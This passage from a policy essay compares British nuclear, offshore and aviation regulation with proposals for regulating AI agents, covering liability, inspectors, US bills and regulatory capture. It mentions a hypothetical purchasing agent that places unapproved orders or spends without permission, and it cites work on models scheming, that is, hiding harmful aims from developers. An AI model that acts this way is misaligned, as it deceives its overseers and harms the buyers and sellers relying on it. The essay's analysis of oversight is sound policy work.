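Delegation is not always a mistake. The FAA had used it for decades while flying became very safe. But the regulator has to hear about important changes, and the people who check the product must be able to report bad news without risking their careers.

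### Standards that keep rising

Strict regulators can also demand too much. Fingleton argues that the nuclear system punishes failure but cannot reward success, so regulators and companies avoid blame by asking for more precautions. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little financial reason to resist expensive demands.

EDF, the French company building Hinkley Point C, said in 2024 that British rules had required 7,000 changes to its reactor design, with 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. EDF gave these figures while explaining why the project was late and over budget, and they do not show how much risk each change removed. At least one change addressed a real weakness. In 2009 British, French and Finnish regulators objected that the reactor's everyday controls and its safety system were too closely connected, so one fault might disable both. The British version gained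 a backup that does not use computers.

By contrast, the air filters that Fingleton criticises removed almost no risk. Regulators can reply that they set goals and leave companies to choose the design, so the companies may be responsible for some of the excess. Fingleton accepts that the industry has an excellent safety record, but this does not show that every precaution was worth its cost.

A regulator of AI agents could make the same mistake by tightening the limit whenever the average developer improved. A better reason to tighten it would be that a cheap new safeguard, such as the purchasing agent's payment lock, had become available.

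### Who is responsible for an agent

A nuclear site has a fence and one licensed operator, but several parties influence what an AI agent does. Suppose the purchasing agent orders a photocopier that nobody approved. The developer's latest update may have made it misread replies, the company may have switched off confirmations to save time, or an employee may have told it to stop asking. More than one of these may be true.

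British workplace law deals with shared responsibility by giving several parties overlapping duties. The 1974 Act covers employers, workers, and the designers and suppliers of equipment. An employer cannot escape its duty by hiring a contractor. In R v Associated Octel (1996), a fire badly burned a contractor's employee who was repairing a tank at a chemical plant. The House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction because the repair was part of running its business.

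Nuclear law is simpler for the victim. The operator alone is liable to outsiders for most nuclear damage, even if it was not at fault, so an injured neighbour does not have to find out who made a faulty valve.

American proposals differ on when AI companies should be liable for harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided by fault. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes this proposal and strongly agrees that regulation should not weaken liability. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would instead hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

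Neither rule suits a seller who has lost £40. Dividing responsibility by fault would require the seller to get records from both the developer and the company that placed the order. Holding only the developer liable gives the seller one party to pursue, but it may be the wrong one if the company switched off the confirmations.

It would be better for the company that placed the order to compensate the seller first, because the seller already knows which company that is. The company could then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. The developer would still be responsible for faults shared by all copies of its model. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cannot correct or withdraw the copies, so the companies that deploy those models would need to take on more of that responsibility.

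### Can inspectors keep up?

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, but they now write most of the big AI companies' software. British regulators usually take four or five years to assess a new reactor design. If they took that long over a language model, the developer would replace it many times before they finished.

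For routine violations, however, evidence arrives quickly. If the developer tries an update on 1% of the agent's 10 million daily tasks, it gets 100,000 results in a day. If those tasks are independent, the developer can measure a violation rate of 0.05 to within about 0.0014. The regulator also does not need to review every update. Nuclear operators sort changes to their plants by how much they could affect safety, and their regulator concentrates on the most serious. For the purchasing agent, a change in the wording of its emails could go ahead without review, while a new model or permission to spend ten times as much would need approval.

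It is harder for a regulator to know as much as the developer. Amodei and others propose embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the same access as its employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with that access would be more likely to notice a change like Boeing's.

Even an auditor with access can have a conflict of interest. The White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but auditors may hesitate to give bad news to the developer that selects and pays them. British regulators also charge companies for inspectors' time, but a company cannot choose its inspector. An AI regulator could likewise collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself.

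Even a well-informed inspector may be unable to judge a catastrophic risk. *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases* considers the danger that a model is scheming, or hiding harmful aims from its developer. To reduce the existential risk from about 3% to 0.25%, even under several optimistic assumptions, a company would need evidence that was 13 times as likely to appear if the model was safe as if it was not. The essay adds that reaching an 80% chance of safety may be much easier than becoming very confident.

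This is one reason some people prefer simpler limits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that a well-run system based on assessed risk would be ideal, because it would reward companies for safer methods. But such assessments are subjective, so a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. A limit on the computing power a company uses for AI research would be easier to check, though it would reveal little about how often an agent lies or spends money without permission.

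### The proposals in Congress

Britain and the United States each set up a government institute to test advanced AI after the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Both began as research bodies that relied on developers' cooperation and had no legal power to license a model or stop its release. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups complained that voluntary transparency reached "only as far as tech companies will allow", and they wanted the government to set binding standards.

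The US government now has more influence in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes required approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach. But no statute establishes this approach, so a later administration could abandon it, and officials do not have to explain their decisions.

Three legislative proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table also includes Amodei's plan, published on 30 November.

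| Proposal | Who examines the model | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Get approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Meet government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |
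| Amodei's plan | Government agencies or organisations they license, and embedded evaluators | Assess risks before training or internal use, and wait before using a new model to improve the next |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, by letting CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require limits on how fast a developer's models improve and on how much of that work they do without human oversight. Its sponsors' outline also includes civil penalties and incident reporting (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). But somebody would still have to decide how much risk the standards should allow. The same is true of Amodei's plan, which would let the government block a model that posed an "unacceptable risk".

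Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency stop orders, while most other measures would take 18 months. The last deadline for offshore safety cases came seven years after Piper Alpha, so 18 months is quick by comparison, but developers may release several generations of models in those 18 months. Officials would also be able to stop a model before they had agreed on standards for judging it, so the order in which a government builds such a system matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for a stronger CAISI for listing obligations without explaining which ones depend on others.

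In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports giving the government power to block AI models but expects disputed judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent them. Amodei's answer to such disputes is a defined administrative process. British prohibition notices are a useful precedent because an inspector can act at once and a tribunal can review the decision afterwards.

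Amodei would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The wait would give inspectors some time to study a model, although the model could already be on sale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

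### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control, often by making it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

The worry that safety regulation would favor large AI companies is reasonable. Embedded evaluators and repeated risk assessments cost a large company a much smaller share of its revenue than they cost a new one. Large companies also employ most of the experts, so they can influence the tests and later hire the people who run them.

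But parts of the plan are the opposite of what a company seeking protection would normally ask for. The government could block Anthropic's own training runs, and states could pass stricter laws. Anthropic (2026) had also proposed in June that compliance with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability.

All three bills create a more direct risk of capture by placing the regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. Cullen objected to a similar arrangement in the North Sea. Congress could reduce the risk by giving the regulator its own budget and a director whom the commerce secretary cannot overrule on individual cases.

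### Limits on a service used worldwide

Unlike an offshore platform, which stays in one country's waters, an AI agent can buy from sellers in fifty countries. A national regulator can still control access to its own market. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. In January 2025 the same authority moved to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, but people in Italy could still download its open-weight models and run them on their own computers.

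A regulator can also act against the companies that use an agent. If the purchasing company has offices in Italy, Italian inspectors can examine its records even if the developer is in California. This would not help when both the developer and the purchasing company are abroad and only the seller is in Italy, unless the online marketplace or the payment company enforces the limit.

Countries already share the work of regulating aircraft. Most regulators accept much of the FAA's examination of an American aircraft but can still ground it in their own airspace. After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. European regulators then reviewed the aircraft themselves before they let it fly again. For AI, one well-equipped regulator could test a model in detail while others set their own violation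 limits and kept the power to withdraw the model.

The US bills would allow some variation within the country too. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. None of the current versions overrides stronger state laws. This variation is manageable for routine violations, because an operator can set different budgets in different places. But Lifland argues that making catastrophic risks very small probably requires international agreement, because it would take many years of slower development and the US lead over China is much shorter than that.

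### What to carry over and what to change

The British parts could work for AI agents with some changes. A general permit could cover small purchases such as stationery, since it would be unreasonable to make 10,000 companies apply for separate licences. A company would apply individually only if its agent bought medicines or made large payments. The table shows how well each part meets the four tests of legitimacy: authority, hearing, reasons and revision.

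| Part | Change needed for AI agents | Strongest on | Weakest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutyholder | Overlapping duties, with the deployer compensating outsiders first | Authority, if a legislature assigns the duties | Hearing, because the company still makes the first decision |
| Licence | Individual approval only for dangerous uses | Revision, because the regulator can change its conditions | Hearing, unless the public can comment before approval |
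| Safety case | A short document that leads to operating rules | Reasons, if the company publishes it | Authority, because the company writes it |
| Inspectors | Employee-like access, with the regulator choosing and paying them | Reasons, if they publish their findings | Authority, because expertise does not entitle them to choose the acceptable risk |
| Power to stop | Lower spending limits or restore an older version before a full shutdown | Revision, because it works quickly | Reasons, because an emergency order may come before a full explanation |
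| Incident reporting | Counts of routine violations and near misses, as well as disasters | Revision, because it supplies new evidence | Authority, because a report decides nothing |

Incident reporting is the easiest part to introduce, since a regulator can collect counts before setting a limit. British employers already report some dangerous events that injured nobody, such as a crane collapsing. An AI regulator should punish a company more heavily for hiding a violation than for committing it, or companies will have a reason not to look for violations.

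Publishing safety cases for AI would depart from offshore practice, where the public generally cannot read them. A company could withhold details that would help an attacker and still publish its violation budget, the evidence for it and the inspector's objections.

People exposed to the risk have the least influence in nearly every part of the system. British offshore law gives workers more influence than most exposed people have. Since 1989 workers have been able to elect safety representatives, and operators must consult them about the safety case. An online marketplace could let its sellers elect representatives too. These representatives would see how many unauthorised orders each agent placed and could object before the regulator approved a higher limit. They would also need money for an independent expert, which the objectors at Sizewell B asked for and did not get.
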